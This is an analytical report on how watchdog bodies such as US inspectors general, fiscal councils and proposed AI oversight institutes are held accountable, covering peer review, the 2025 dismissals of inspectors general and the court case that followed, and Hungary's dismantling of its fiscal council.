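### Answering to the person under scrutiny

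The democratic argument for control by elected officials is strongest for bodies that give orders to the public and weakest for those that report on the government. An FTC commissioner can help impose penalties on a company, and voters who object have a fair claim to see that commissioner replaced. An inspector general has no such power and reports on the President's own departments. If the President can dismiss her at will, she depends for her job on the person whose departments she is checking, as the dismissals of inspectors general since January 2025 illustrate.

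In the chain that Roberts described, the officer answers to the President and the President answers to the people. Voters' control over the President is loose, because they choose one every four years on many issues at once and a second-term President will not face them again. They can punish a President for dismissing an overseer only if they learn what the overseer had found or was about to find, the condition that Maskin and Tirole identified.

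Roberts himself quoted Hamilton's view that the people have two safeguards against those in power: public opinion, and the opportunity to discover misconduct easily. Hamilton was arguing for a single President, who could not hide behind colleagues. But overseers also exist to discover misconduct, so a President who can dismiss them over their findings can weaken one of the safeguards that make a single President answerable. Defenders of dismissal at will can reply that firing an overseer attracts attention, and that Congress and the press can investigate for themselves. However, an inquiry that the replacement quietly drops may escape their notice.

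Overseers can also answer to elected legislators. Giving parliament a say in dismissals, as with ombudsmen and the head of Britain's budget watchdog, keeps overseers accountable without letting the government they oversee dismiss them on its own, although a governing party with enough seats may control the vote. American law leaves less room for this. Under the Supreme Court's earlier rulings, Congress cannot take part in removing officers who carry out the laws, except by impeachment. An American overseer that answers to the legislature instead of the President would therefore probably have to work for Congress and have no power to enforce the law.

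## The case for checking overseers through published work, peers and rival bodies

Advocates of protection and advocates of democratic control both treat the power to dismiss overseers as the main issue. A third group cares more about whether outsiders can inspect an overseer's work and contradict it in public. They think an AI institute should publish its test data, let other laboratories repeat the tests and answer critics who get a different result. Outsiders could then find mistakes in the data however secure the director's post was, and a minister could not withdraw the data by dismissing the director.

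### Professional judgement, targets and rival watchdogs

The public administration scholars Barbara Romzek and Melvin Dubnick distinguished four kinds of accountability in a 1987 article on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Officials may answer to their superiors, to outsiders who enforce legal rules, to politicians and the public, or to the standards of their own profession. NASA at first relied heavily on the judgement of its engineers. Romzek and Dubnick argued that political and budget pressure later weakened this professional accountability, and that this contributed to the disaster. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets advised against flying in the cold, and managers overruled them.

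The article supports leaving technical judgements to technical people. But colleagues with the same employer and training can share a blind spot, so someone outside the organisation must also be able to check those judgements.

Outside scrutiny can do harm when it relies on targets. In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill criticised the spread of targets in British public services, arguing that officials pick indicators because they are easy to measure and professionals then work to the indicator instead of the purpose of their work. She preferred "intelligent accountability", in which professionals explain their work to independent people who know enough to judge it. An AI institute required to test a fixed number of models each year could meet its target with shallow tests, but a reviewer who understood the tests would notice.

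Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) proposes giving a public-interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in the regulator's negotiations with industry, and the same power to sue. Regulators and companies that cooperate often get better results than ones that fight over every rule, but their closeness also makes corrupt bargains easier. The group would have a reason to object to such bargains, and if companies won it over, a rival group could compete for its place.

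Adding checkers helps much less if they all depend on the same evidence. Suppose an overseer fails to report a serious fault, and each of three outside bodies has a 50 per cent chance of noticing it. If they work independently and use separate evidence, the chance that all three miss it is 1 in 8. If all three rely on the overseer's summary, they will tend to miss the fault together, and that chance could be close to 1 in 2.

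### How peer review works

American inspectors general have the most developed system. They belong to the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which oversees individual offices mainly through peer reviews and a committee on misconduct, according to the Congressional Research Service.

An office's audit work must go through peer review every three years. The reviewers must be independent of the office and, according to AmeriCorps OIG's *Peer Reviews*, come from another federal audit body. They check whether the office's quality controls are sound and give reasonable assurance that staff follow auditing standards. The National Endowment for the Arts' *External Peer Reviews* lists three ratings: pass, pass with deficiencies, and fail. *Peer Review Reporting* (2012), a set of slides, roughly equates a fail with what earlier review guides called an adverse opinion,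 and describes reporting results as a matter of "reasonableness and judgment".

These reviews cover how an office works more than what it chooses to work on, so an office that avoided its agency's worst scandals could still pass. CIGIE's *IG Peer Reviews* page publishes the schedule for 2026 to 2028 and the reviewers' checklists, so offices can prepare, which would make a high pass rate hard to interpret.

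Peer reviewers sometimes fault a colleague's office. In July 2010 reviewers from other inspectors general's offices found that the investigations division of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction did not meet the council's minimum standards. Senators from both parties had been pressing for the removal of Arnold Fields, the special inspector general, who announced his resignation in January 2011. The reviewers could not dismiss Fields, but they gave the senators evidence that did not come from politicians.

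Britain's fiscal council, the Office for Budget Responsibility, must by law have an outside review at least every five years. Kevin Page, formerly Canada's parliamentary budget officer, carried out the 2014 review and the OECD the 2020 one, and both were largely favourable. The office's non-executive members choose the reviewer, so they could pick a sympathetic one. The office also regularly publishes a comparison of its past forecasts with what happened, so anyone can see its errors between reviews.

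Nobody later learns the right answer to a complaint, so ombudsmen can't compare their decisions with it. Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman commissioned a peer review in 2018, led by Ireland's ombudsman, Peter Tyndall. The panel found that the organisation was improving after a difficult period.

An office that expects a bad result can avoid voluntary review by not asking for it. The Association of Inspectors General's *Peer Review* programme works by request, and an office can join through a staff member's membership. Its reviewers give the inspector general an opinion letter that summarises any exceptions, and may describe deficiencies in a separate letter to management.

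### The committee that investigates inspectors general

CIGIE's Integrity Committee handles allegations of misconduct against inspectors general and their senior staff. Most of its members are inspectors general, and the FBI and the Office of Government Ethics each send a representative. The committee has a few staff of its own and relies on an inspector general's office that volunteers to carry out each investigation. The committee then reports its findings to whoever appointed the accused, and only that person can impose a penalty.

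The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal bodies for Congress, examined the committee's work from October 2020 to March 2025. Its *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) counted 16,245 complaints, 460 cases opened for review and 15 completed investigations. Many complaints may have been baseless or concerned people outside the committee's remit, so the small share investigated does not show that the committee protects colleagues. It is more worrying that one staff member decided alone which complaints were frivolous. The committee's standards require a lawyer to check those decisions, but its chair dropped the check in January 2021.

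The law gives the committee 150 days to finish an investigation, after which it must keep Congress informed. Five investigations that GAO examined closely took between 427 and 1,246 days. The investigating offices failed to send 37 of the 90 monthly progress reports they owed the committee. The committee told GAO it had trouble finding offices willing to help. It also assumed that ordinary peer reviews would catch poor investigations, but had no process for checking that they did.

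In four of the five cases, the committee's final report differed from the investigating office's conclusions. In two, it cleared officials of allegations that the investigators considered proved. In a third it was harsher, treating an allegation as fully proved when the investigators had found it only partly proved. In the fourth, it left out three allegations that the investigators had rejected. The committee failed to explain some of these differences. GAO chose the five cases for variety, not at random, so they cannot show a general bias towards leniency.

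Readers could spot these disagreements only because the committee attached the investigators' report to its own. The committee's lawyer told GAO that it had recently decided to tell investigators to stop stating whether allegations were proved. This change would end the apparent contradictions but also deprive outsiders of a second opinion.

### The Cuffari case

The committee's best-known case concerns Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, whom President Trump appointed in his first term. In late 2019 the committee declined to investigate complaints against Cuffari and complaints he had made against three senior employees. It later reopened the matter. *A Watchdog's War on Oversight*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes an investigation that lasted more than three years, during which Cuffari sued the committee and his office refused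 to let an official answer questions. POGO, a campaign group, was not a neutral observer, as it had called for Cuffari's dismissal.

On 2 October 2024 the committee sent its findings to President Biden. According to POGO's *DHS Watchdog Repeatedly Misled Congress, Federal Probe Finds*, the committee concluded that Cuffari had misled Congress and had abused his authority by spending about $1.4 million on a law firm to investigate former employees who had reported concerns about him. It recommended action "up to and including removal", but Biden took no action. Government Executive's *Democrats ask watchdog marked by past controversy to expedite reviews of ICE* (2026) reported that Cuffari was still in office in February 2026, although Trump had by then dismissed many other inspectors general.

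Cuffari's defenders have a fair complaint about the delay. In a letter published by Rep. Hageman's office, House Republicans called the committee's failure to act on his allegations in 2019 a "dereliction" and raised questions about political bias. But Trump had appointed the head of the office that investigated Cuffari, which makes simple partisanship less likely. Whatever his own conduct, Cuffari has still challenged the department he oversees. In March 2026 his office, DHS OIG, wrote to Congress about the department's obstruction of its access to information.

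Peers in this case took almost five years to establish the facts, and then Biden, the only person who could act on them, did not. Publication and peer judgement therefore cannot fully replace someone with the power to dismiss an overseer. They can make it harder for that person to remove a good overseer on a pretext, and embarrassing to keep a bad one, though embarrassment was evidently not enough in Biden's case.

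### Who should investigate instead

Allison Lerner, a former chair of CIGIE, said the current arrangement "looks like IGs pitted against IGs". In Government Executive's *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (2026), she suggested moving the committee to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower cases. Mark Greenblatt, the former Interior inspector general, agreed that it should leave CIGIE but warned that a partisan could run its new home. Trump removed the previous special counsel, whose term had not ended. The committee also handles complaints against the special counsel, so if it moved there, Congress would have to find someone else to investigate those.

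A House Republican proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725* (2026), would abolish CIGIE and any of its functions that the bill does not place elsewhere. The House oversight committee approved the bill in July 2026, and the full House had not scheduled a vote by late September. Supporters cited GAO's findings, but none of GAO's eight recommendations called for abolition. They called for better procedures, and CIGIE accepted them all.

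CREW's *Oversight committee should reject legislation abolishing CIGIE* says the bill would eliminate the Integrity Committee and give some of the council's other work to the White House budget office. American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026) objects that this would expose inspectors general to White House interference. Both groups campaign against the bill, but the objection is sound, because the budget office works for the President, whose agencies inspectors general audit. The budget office had already held up CIGIE's funds in 2025.

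Keeping the council would not be enough either, because peers' independence depends on who appoints them. A President who replaces enough inspectors general also replaces the peers who would review the rest. The council's chair, Cheryl Mason, had advised the Secretary of Veterans Affairs before becoming that department's inspector general, and Government Executive's *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2026) reports that Democrats and campaign groups questioned her independence.

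### Too many account-holders

Jonathan Koppell, an American political scientist, used the term "multiple accountabilities disorder" for the trouble an organisation has when it tries to be accountable in several incompatible senses. In a 2005 article he listed five: being open, facing consequences, obeying whoever is in charge, following rules, and responding to the needs of the people served. His example was ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. It tried to be accountable in the wrong senses, or in all of them, and ended up pleasing hardly anyone.

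An AI institute could easily develop the same disorder. Ministers want quick private advice, companies want their secrets kept, MPs want disclosure and scientists want enough detail to repeat the tests. Publishing everything would please the scientists, but companies might then stop giving the institute access to their models.

An overseer that answers to several bodies can also turn to the most lenient one for support. While the Integrity Committee investigated him, Cuffari and his aides took their grievances to sympathetic members of Congress, who then sent the committee critical questions. Members of Congress are entitled to ask such questions, and the committee had made mistakes. But Cuffari gained allies with some power over his investigators.

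Dividing the work of checking an overseer among several groups would help. If auditors examine spending, scientists examine methods and a parliamentary committee hears the overseer's explanations, a director cannot answer criticism of the tests by pointing to clean accounts. This works only if each group publishes its conclusions, so that the others can notice when one is unusually lenient.

### Layered oversight of AI

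Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* applies the plural approach to AI. The article, by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, argues that companies drop safety promises under competitive pressure and that governments punish companies for political reasons. It proposes independent boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and councils of users, all working at once. The boards would make binding decisions, choose their own members and be funded by the industry as a whole. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026) records a panel discussion of a further proposal, to add private verifiers licensed by government.

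The article says these bodies should answer only to the public interest, but no one could then summon a board, question it or replace its members. In Bovens's terms, the board would have no account-holder. The article calls "self-selected accountability" a contradiction when companies pick their overseers, yet a board that picks its own successors has a similar problem. Whoever distributed the industry fund would gain influence over every body that depended on it.

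Rival bodies could fill part of the gap by checking one another, as Ayres and Braithwaite proposed for public-interest groups, but they would need access to the evidence. A university laboratory cannot repeat a test on an unreleased model without the company's permission, and an institute should not publish a result that explains how to make a pathogen. A few people with security clearance or another government's institute would have to review such tests, and the public would have to trust their verdict without seeing the data.

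## Dismissal: what happened to inspectors general in the United States

The long record of American inspectors general can help test these arguments. Two presidents have dismissed them in large numbers, Congress has twice tightened the rules on dismissal, and a federal judge has had to decide what to do when a President ignored those rules.

### The rules on dismissal

Before the Inspector General Act of 1978, an agency's auditors could work for the managers whose programmes they audited. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate committee that handled the bill wanted to remove this "inherent conflict of interest". The Act set up 12 inspectors general, and later laws added the rest. In the larger agencies, the President nominates them and the Senate confirms them. The President must choose them without regard to party, based on their integrity and their ability in fields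 such as accounting, law or investigations. Nearly all serve without a fixed term.

The President can also remove them. Congress has never limited the reasons for removal, but it does require the President to explain the removal to Congress. A 2008 law required written notice to both houses at least 30 days beforehand. The Securing Inspector General Independence Act of 2022 added that the notice must give a "substantive rationale" and disclose any inquiry into the inspector general. It also restricted the President's ability to get around the notice period by putting the inspector general on leave. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the President must now usually give 15 days' notice of such leave, and cannot impose it during the 30-day period without a specific finding that justifies it.

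The 2022 law also limited who could take over. An inspector general's chosen deputy steps in automatically. The President may pick someone else, but only after 30 days' notice, and that person must have worked in an inspector general's office for at least 90 of the previous 365 days. *Congress's Anti-Removal Power in Action*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argued that this would deter opportunistic dismissals because everyone in these offices except the inspector general was a career employee, so a President would struggle to install an ally.

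Of the 70 inspectors general, only the Postal Service's has for-cause protection against dismissal. The Inspector General Act lists no forbidden reasons for dismissing the others. A President could apparently comply with the Act by sending Congress a detailed letter complaining about an unwelcome report, then waiting 30 days before dismissing the inspector general.

### Dismissals before 2025

Ronald Reagan dismissed all the inspectors general he inherited when he took office in January 1981, and later renominated five of them. But according to the think tank CBPP (2025), presidents of both parties traditionally kept their predecessors' inspectors general, to avoid even the appearance of installing loyalists. Barack Obama removed one in 2009, his first year in office.

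Over two months in the spring of 2020, Donald Trump removed or replaced two permanent and two acting inspectors general, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* (2021). Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, had sent Congress a whistleblower's complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine. Steve Linick was investigating the Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo. Glenn Fine, the acting inspector general at the Defense Department, had just become chair of the committee overseeing over $2 trillion in pandemic aid. Christi Grimm, the acting inspector general at the health department, had reported shortages of tests and medical supplies.

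Motive is easier to infer in these cases than in a mass dismissal, because each person was doing something that threatened the President or his colleagues. The New York City Bar Association's *Protecting the Independence of the Federal Inspector General Offices* points out that, by Trump's own words, he removed Atkinson for forwarding the complaint. The association also complained that Trump had given neither proper notice nor adequate reasons for removing Atkinson and Fine.

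Eight senators from both parties wrote to Trump that Congress intended inspectors general to be removed only for clear wrongdoing or failure to do the job. POGO's *Former Inspectors General Call on Congress to Pass Overdue Reforms* records that former inspectors general asked Congress to write that standard into law. Congress instead adopted a stricter notice rule in 2022. Joe Biden followed that rule when he removed the Railroad Retirement Board's inspector general in 2024, so the procedure was workable.

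### The dismissals of January 2025

On the night of 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. Each received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and agency heads then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Congress had received no notice. The Congressional Research Service counts 18 dismissals that night, and *Undoing Accountability*, a March 2026 report by the campaign group Public Citizen, counts 21 in total since that January.

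Trump told reporters that he did not know the people he had dismissed, but had heard that some were unfair or not doing their jobs. He called the dismissals "a very standard thing to do", though only Reagan had done anything similar. The White House described those dismissed as "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" (Government Executive, 2025), but some were Trump's own first-term appointees.

Critics saw the firings as an attempt to stop investigations. American Oversight's *Trump's Illegal Firing of Inspectors General* lists several inquiries that touched companies owned by Elon Musk, then a close ally of the President. The Defense Department's inspector general, Robert Storch, had opened a review of how SpaceX reported information meant to protect state secrets, and the Agriculture Department's inspector general had investigated Neuralink. The pattern is suggestive but weak evidence of that motive,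 because Musk's companies deal with many agencies and dismissing 17 inspectors general at random would probably have removed some who were examining them.

Among cabinet departments, only the inspectors general of Justice and Homeland Security kept their posts. Only months earlier, a panel of his peers had found that the Homeland Security inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, had abused his authority. If poor performance had been the test, he would have been the obvious person to dismiss. Keeping him doesn't show why the others were dismissed, but it makes the President's stated concern about people not doing their jobs hard to believe.

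### The court case

Eight of the dismissed officials sued in February 2025 (*Storch v. Hegseth*). They argued that Trump had broken the Act by giving neither notice nor specific reasons, and asked the court to restore them to their posts. Eric Soskin, who had lost his own post as the Transportation Department's inspector general, filed a brief supporting the government, according to the docket on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page on the case.

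On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but refused to reinstate anyone. "President Trump violated the IGA. That much is obvious," she wrote, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. A court will normally order an official's return only if the official would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot compensate for. If Reyes reinstated the plaintiffs, Trump could send Congress a proper notice and remove them again 30 days later. The breach had therefore deprived them of only 30 days in office, which she concluded was not irreparable harm.

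Reyes did not settle whether the notice rule is constitutional, and she postponed the plaintiffs' remaining claims until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. In *District Court Ruling on Dismissal of IGs*, Mark Greenblatt, one of those dismissed, welcomed her finding that the dismissals were illegal. But she made that finding in an opinion that denied the plaintiffs what they wanted, and it was not a final judgment in their favour.

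*Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, concerned limits on a President's reasons for dismissal, so it did not directly settle whether Congress may require notice. On 20 July Reyes told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and set deadlines in August. The docket showed no further decision as of 22 July. The plaintiffs were still seeking back pay, among other things.

### Replacements and vacancies

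Trump began nominating successors in March 2025, while the case was pending. He chose Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, for the Labor Department, and Cheryl Mason, an adviser to the department's secretary, for Veterans Affairs. In *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (2026), Katz and Alms reported that Mason had delayed her office's move to a new building for months because she wanted a private bathroom. Their sources were anonymous, and the sum may be small. But inspectors general have investigated cabinet secretaries over office renovations, and a complaint about Mason's bathroom would go to a committee of the council that she chairs.

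Nearly 70 per cent of the presidentially appointed inspector general posts had a permanent holder when Trump took office. After the removals and some resignations, more than three-quarters were vacant, according to *President Trump’s firing of inspectors general threatens government accountability and efficiency* by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonpartisan group that has criticised the administration's treatment of federal staff. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service described vacancies as persistently high and attributed this partly to slow nominations and Senate action.

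The limits on acting officials did not stop the administration from intervening in these offices. Trump replaced the acting inspectors general at five agencies in 2025, according to Government Executive's *Inspectors general targeted for funding cuts in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). By mid-2026 political appointees also held management jobs in some offices, and an appointee who has spent 90 days in such an office may qualify to run one. This undermines the *Yale Journal on Regulation* argument, which assumed that everyone below the inspector general was a career employee.

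### Money and lost reports

In September 2025 the White House budget office also declined to release money that Congress had approved for CIGIE, the inspectors general's council, and the council shut down for more than a month. Its public library of reports went offline, along with many offices' websites and forms for reporting fraud. A former inspector general told CBS News that nearly 30 offices relied on the council to host their sites. Greenblatt alleged that the motive was revenge for the council's investigation of an official from Trump's first term. The budget office released funds in November.

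The President's budget for fiscal 2027 proposed cutting the budgets of the cabinet departments' inspectors general by an average of 12 per cent from their 2024 levels. Congress had refused earlier requests for cuts. Katz and Alms also reported cancelled reports and deleted web pages.

### What the performance figures can show

The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) compared the output of cabinet departments' inspectors general in the six months to March 2026 with their average for 2020 to 2024. Audit reports fell by 15 per cent and investigative reports by 25 per cent. The Education Department's office issued 66 per cent fewer audits. By May 2026 the average office had 19 per cent fewer staff than in December 2024. The Treasury, Education and Housing offices lost the most staff and also had the steepest falls in investigative reports, with each issuing less than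 half as many as before.

These figures are good evidence of a decline in activity, and the match between lost staff and lost investigations suggests that staff losses were one cause. But the figures do not isolate the effect of the dismissals, because staff cuts and a 43-day government shutdown hit the same offices in the same period. Only two cabinet inspectors general were spared, which leaves almost no comparison group. The Partnership also acknowledges that it counted reports without weighing them, so a review of one clinic counts as much as a review of a whole department. Frightened staff could keep up the number of reports by choosing harmless subjects, so the count could miss the damage that defenders of protection fear most.

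Inspectors general prefer to cite the savings they identify. Their council credited them with nearly $66 billion in potential savings in fiscal 2025, along with almost 4,000 prosecutions, according to the National Law Review. The offices cost roughly $4 billion a year in total, so they identified about $16 in potential savings for each dollar spent.

The ratio overstates the value of inspectors general because it counts potential savings. If auditors report that a contract wastes $1 billion and the agency keeps paying, the billion may still count. The total can also include money that courts order fraudsters to repay, much of which they may never pay, and some of which prosecutors might have recovered without an inspector general. One very large case can raise the total for a whole year. The 2025 figure is also weak evidence about the effect of the dismissals, since much of the work behind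 it began under the people Trump removed.

Judging inspectors general by savings also favours some kinds of work over others. An inquiry into whether a cabinet secretary lied to Congress may save no money. POGO has long complained that the statistics the law requires, such as the value of disallowed costs, describe an office's output but give little indication of whether government improved. Supporters of the dismissed officials use the same numbers. Cornett (2025), in *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump*, argued that their potential savings exceeded anything produced by Musk's cost-cutting team, a comparison that has all the same problems.

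Evidence on acting inspectors general is mainly opinion. GAO surveyed people in the offices for a 2018 report on vacancies. Some permanent inspectors general and staff said that acting inspectors general were no less independent, since they had the same legal powers, met the same standards and were usually career employees. Others have argued that acting officials cannot easily plan for the long term, and that those who want the permanent job have a reason not to upset whoever makes the appointment. The council told Senate leaders in 2016 that people would inevitably see a permanent inspector general as more independent.

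A survey can show how insiders regard acting officials, but people are poor judges of their own independence. The answers also don't apply well to 2026. They were reassuring partly because acting officials were career staff, and the administration has since moved people with political ties into inspector general offices.

### The case for the administration

Some people inside the system think it is doing well. An acting inspector general told a government accounting conference in July 2026 that this was "the best time to be in the inspector general community" because of the attention to fraud (Newhouse, 2026). Fraud in pandemic relief showed that auditors who arrive after the money has gone can recover only part of it, so it makes sense to involve them while officials are designing a programme. The Biden administration held joint meetings for this purpose, and in March 2026 Trump created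 an anti-fraud task force that includes inspectors general.

The Congressional Research Service warns that inspectors general may later have to criticise safeguards they helped to design. Fraud is also the subject a President and an inspector general are least likely to disagree about, since the culprits are usually contractors, grant recipients or people claiming benefits. An office could do excellent work on these cases while ignoring the department's leaders. The drop in investigative reports is also hard to reconcile with the claim of a new drive against fraud, because these offices build fraud cases through investigations.

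The constitutional defence of the dismissals is that a President may choose his own auditors. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, told the court that inspectors general could do their work under leaders whom the President selects or retains, and who are therefore accountable to voters through him. Florida and 19 other states also backed the government. Some people doubted at first that the dismissals were illegal. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Was It Legal for Trump to Fire Seventeen Inspectors General Without Notice?* (2025) quoted the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith, who was not sure that they were.

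The Act already accommodates much of this argument by giving the President the power to remove inspectors general. A new President might reasonably distrust an auditor whom a rival picked, but the President is also one of the people under scrutiny. Listed companies normally have outside directors choose the auditor because the chief executive is in a similar position. The argument also does not explain the missing notice. A President sure of his right to new auditors could have sent Congress his reasons in writing and had the new auditors a month later.

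### What the notice rule achieved

The notice rule was meant to give Congress the President's reasons for a dismissal and 30 days to object. In January 2025 Congress got neither. The judge's reasoning then showed how weak the rule was in court. Because the law promised inspectors general only 30 more days in office, breaking it took only 30 days from them. Unless Congress punishes the breach, a President has an incentive to ignore the rule. Doing so creates the vacancy at once, avoids a month of defending the dismissal in public, and risks, at most, a bill for back pay.

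The notice requirement gave the plaintiffs a case and the judge a clear standard, and the judge ruled that the President had broken the law. It also gave senators a specific violation to object to. Charles Grassley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, promptly wrote to Trump about the missing notice, but the Senate went on to consider replacements for the dismissed inspectors general.

Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* describes the legal protections as "super-thin" and says they have given no protection in practice. It attributes inspectors general's past independence mainly to custom, which Congress used to enforce. The record fits this account well. Presidents rarely dismissed inspectors general between 1981 and 2020, though they always had the power to, and the 2022 law failed the first time it was seriously tested.

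For-cause protection would at least have changed the argument about reinstatement, because the judge could not have reasoned that the President was free to remove the same people a month later without alleging fault. After *Slaughter*, it is doubtful whether the Supreme Court would allow such protection.

### Proposals for reform

In September 2026 a panel of former leaders of the council discussed repairs, Government Executive reported. One idea was an automatic budget cut after an improper dismissal. This would not require a judge to find irreparable harm, the finding the plaintiffs failed to get. But if the cut fell on the agency, it could reward an administration that wanted both to remove the inspector general and to shrink the agency.

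*Trump v. Cook*, the Federal Reserve ruling, might partly support protection for inspectors general. Its reasoning about pretexts would fit their case, but its historical exception would not, since Congress created their office in the 1970s.

Former leaders also want Congress to fund the council directly. Its money comes mostly from its members' budgets, and the inspectors general have asked several times for a separate appropriation. That would make its funding steadier, but it would not have prevented the council's 2025 shutdown, when the budget office withheld funds that Congress had already approved, unless the law also required the office to release the money.

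Just Security's *Should Inspectors General Be Moved to the Legislative Branch* considers the larger change of having inspectors general work for Congress, so that the President could not dismiss them. They might then lose their place inside the agency, direct access to its records and staff who know its programmes, all of which make them useful. Congress already has GAO to audit agencies from outside.

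A November commentary, Federal News Network's *Focus on how a ‘good’ inspector general performs* (2026), proposes judging inspectors general on concrete performance factors, while acknowledging that this would not solve every problem. Agreed factors would make it easier to remove a weak inspector general and harder to present a political dismissal as a judgement on performance. But if the factors were savings and report counts, an inspector general could score well by pursuing contractors without investigating the agency's head. Peer reviewers would be better placed to judge whether an office had tackled its agency's most serious problems, but POGO has criticised their current reviews for not assessing the quality or effectiveness of the work.

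## Budgets and abolition: what happened to fiscal councils

A government can also silence an overseer without dismissing her, by taking away her staff, money or legal duties. A budget cut can pass for ordinary thrift, whereas dismissals make headlines and sometimes lead to lawsuits. Hungary's government did this openly to its fiscal council in 2010. Enough other countries now have fiscal councils for economists to study whether the councils make a difference.

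### Hungary's first council

In 2006 Hungary had the largest budget deficit in the European Union, at nearly 10 per cent of GDP. Two years later, as part of a rescue programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the EU, its parliament created a fiscal council with three members and its own staff. The council's chairman, Kopits (2011), gives the fullest account of what followed, including the loss of his own job, in *Independent Fiscal Institutions*.

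The law protected the council better than American law protects most inspectors general. Members served a single nine-year term, longer than two electoral cycles, and could not have been active in a party in the previous four years. Parliament could remove them only for cause. Public bodies had to hand over any data the council needed, including confidential data, within two weeks. The council's weak point was its budget, which parliament set.

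The council could not block a budget, so it relied on publicity. When members of parliament proposed some 1,400 amendments to the 2010 budget, the council's staff picked about 300 and estimated their cost in three days. The vast majority of these broke the rule against adding to the deficit, and the council published its calculations. The Socialist government wanted to stop reporting the losses of state-owned companies but dropped the idea after the council objected. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in 2010, then revived the proposal and passed it.

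In November 2010 the council reviewed Fidesz's budget for 2011, and its criticism was fairly measured. MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010), a news agency report, records that the council could not see how the government had derived its main figures from its economic assumptions, but still expected the deficit to fall to 3.7 per cent of GDP. According to Kopits, the council also thought the medium-term projections were far too optimistic because the government expected too much growth from a flat income tax.

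A Fidesz member of parliament then proposed cutting the council's funding to a tiny fraction of what it had requested. The government later planned to disband the council's staff, change its membership and narrow its duties. Parliament passed these changes despite a petition signed by more than 700 academics and public figures and a protest in the *Financial Times* by the heads of the Swedish, British and Dutch councils.

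The new council had an unpaid, part-time chair chosen by the President of the Republic. The governor of the central bank and the head of the State Audit Office held the other two seats because of their jobs. The council had no staff, and the law limited it to a broad opinion on the budget bill. Because Parliament made these changes by law, it never had to accuse the old council's members of anything. Fidesz had already put its own members of parliament into the presidency and the audit office, which gave it influence over two of the three seats. Kopits resigned with effect from 8 February 2011, blaming an "evident cessation of trust" in him and the lack of continuity between the two councils, as AP's *Head of Hungary's diluted Fiscal Council resigns* reported.

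The official reason the Hungarian parliament got rid of the fiscal council's forecasters was to save money. Fidesz could also have complained about the quality of the forecasts. The government's *The black holes of the 2010 budget* mentions the council's cost while arguing that the Socialists' deficit target of 3.8 per cent of GDP for 2010 was unrealistic and that the true figure could reach 7 or 8 per cent. The council had judged official forecasts in this period broadly compatible with its own. But if it had been too easy on the Socialists, parliament should have improved the council's forecasting instead.

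Fidesz also tried to oust the central bank governor but failed, because the European Central Bank objected that this would break the Maastricht Treaty. Kopits thinks that probably only similar EU standards for fiscal councils could have saved his council. With two-thirds of the seats, Fidesz could amend the constitution, so no Hungarian law could have bound it.

The weakened council later gained a power the first one never had, to withhold approval from a budget that broke the constitutional rule on reducing public debt. This veto has mattered little in practice. The council's chairman, Gábor Horváth, has said that it covers only whether a draft meets the formal debt rule, as reported in the Hungarian news article *Újabb ütést vitt be a Tisza* (Tóbiás, 2026). In July 2026 a new government proposed replacing the veto with a right to give an opinion, and giving the council its own line in parliament's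 part of the budget. That could be a good exchange for the council, since a steady budget can pay for analysts. But the new government has not made Hungarian offices more secure in general. The same week, parliament passed a constitutional amendment that ended the President's term early and allowed holders of high public office to be recalled, as reported in *Megszavazták az Alaptörvény-módosítást, benne Sulyok Tamás és Polt Péter eltávolításával* (Zádori, 2026).

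### Canada and Sweden

Governments in Canada and Sweden also cut their councils' funding, or threatened to, after critical assessments, and the Canadian government was slow to hand over data. Kopits mentions both cases only briefly. Neither government went as far as Hungary's, and both councils were still on the IMF's list of working institutions at the end of 2016.

Kopits credits public opinion and financial markets, alerted by the press, with protecting councils in this position. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hungary's council also had a sympathetic press, a petition and an adverse market reaction, and it was not protected. Publicity probably works best on a government that needs other people's votes. Venezuela's congressional budget office, modelled largely on the American one, lasted three years before President Hugo Chávez closed it in 2000.

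### Whether councils improve budgets

There were 54 fiscal councils at the end of 2024, more than twice as many as in 2010, according to *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025). The case for protecting councils from budget cuts depends on whether they do anything useful.

Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, looked for an effect of fiscal councils using the IMF's list of 39 councils at the end of 2016. They compared official forecasts of economic growth and of the budget balance before interest payments with the outcomes, checking the direction of the errors for optimism and their size for inaccuracy. They also measured how closely governments kept to their own fiscal rules, such as ceilings on deficits or spending.

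Fiscal councils were associated with better compliance with fiscal rules and with budget forecasts that were more accurate and "possibly" less optimistic. Beetsma and colleagues call this evidence tentative. Earlier IMF research linked better results to council features such as operational independence from politics, a role in producing or checking forecasts, and a strong presence in public debate.

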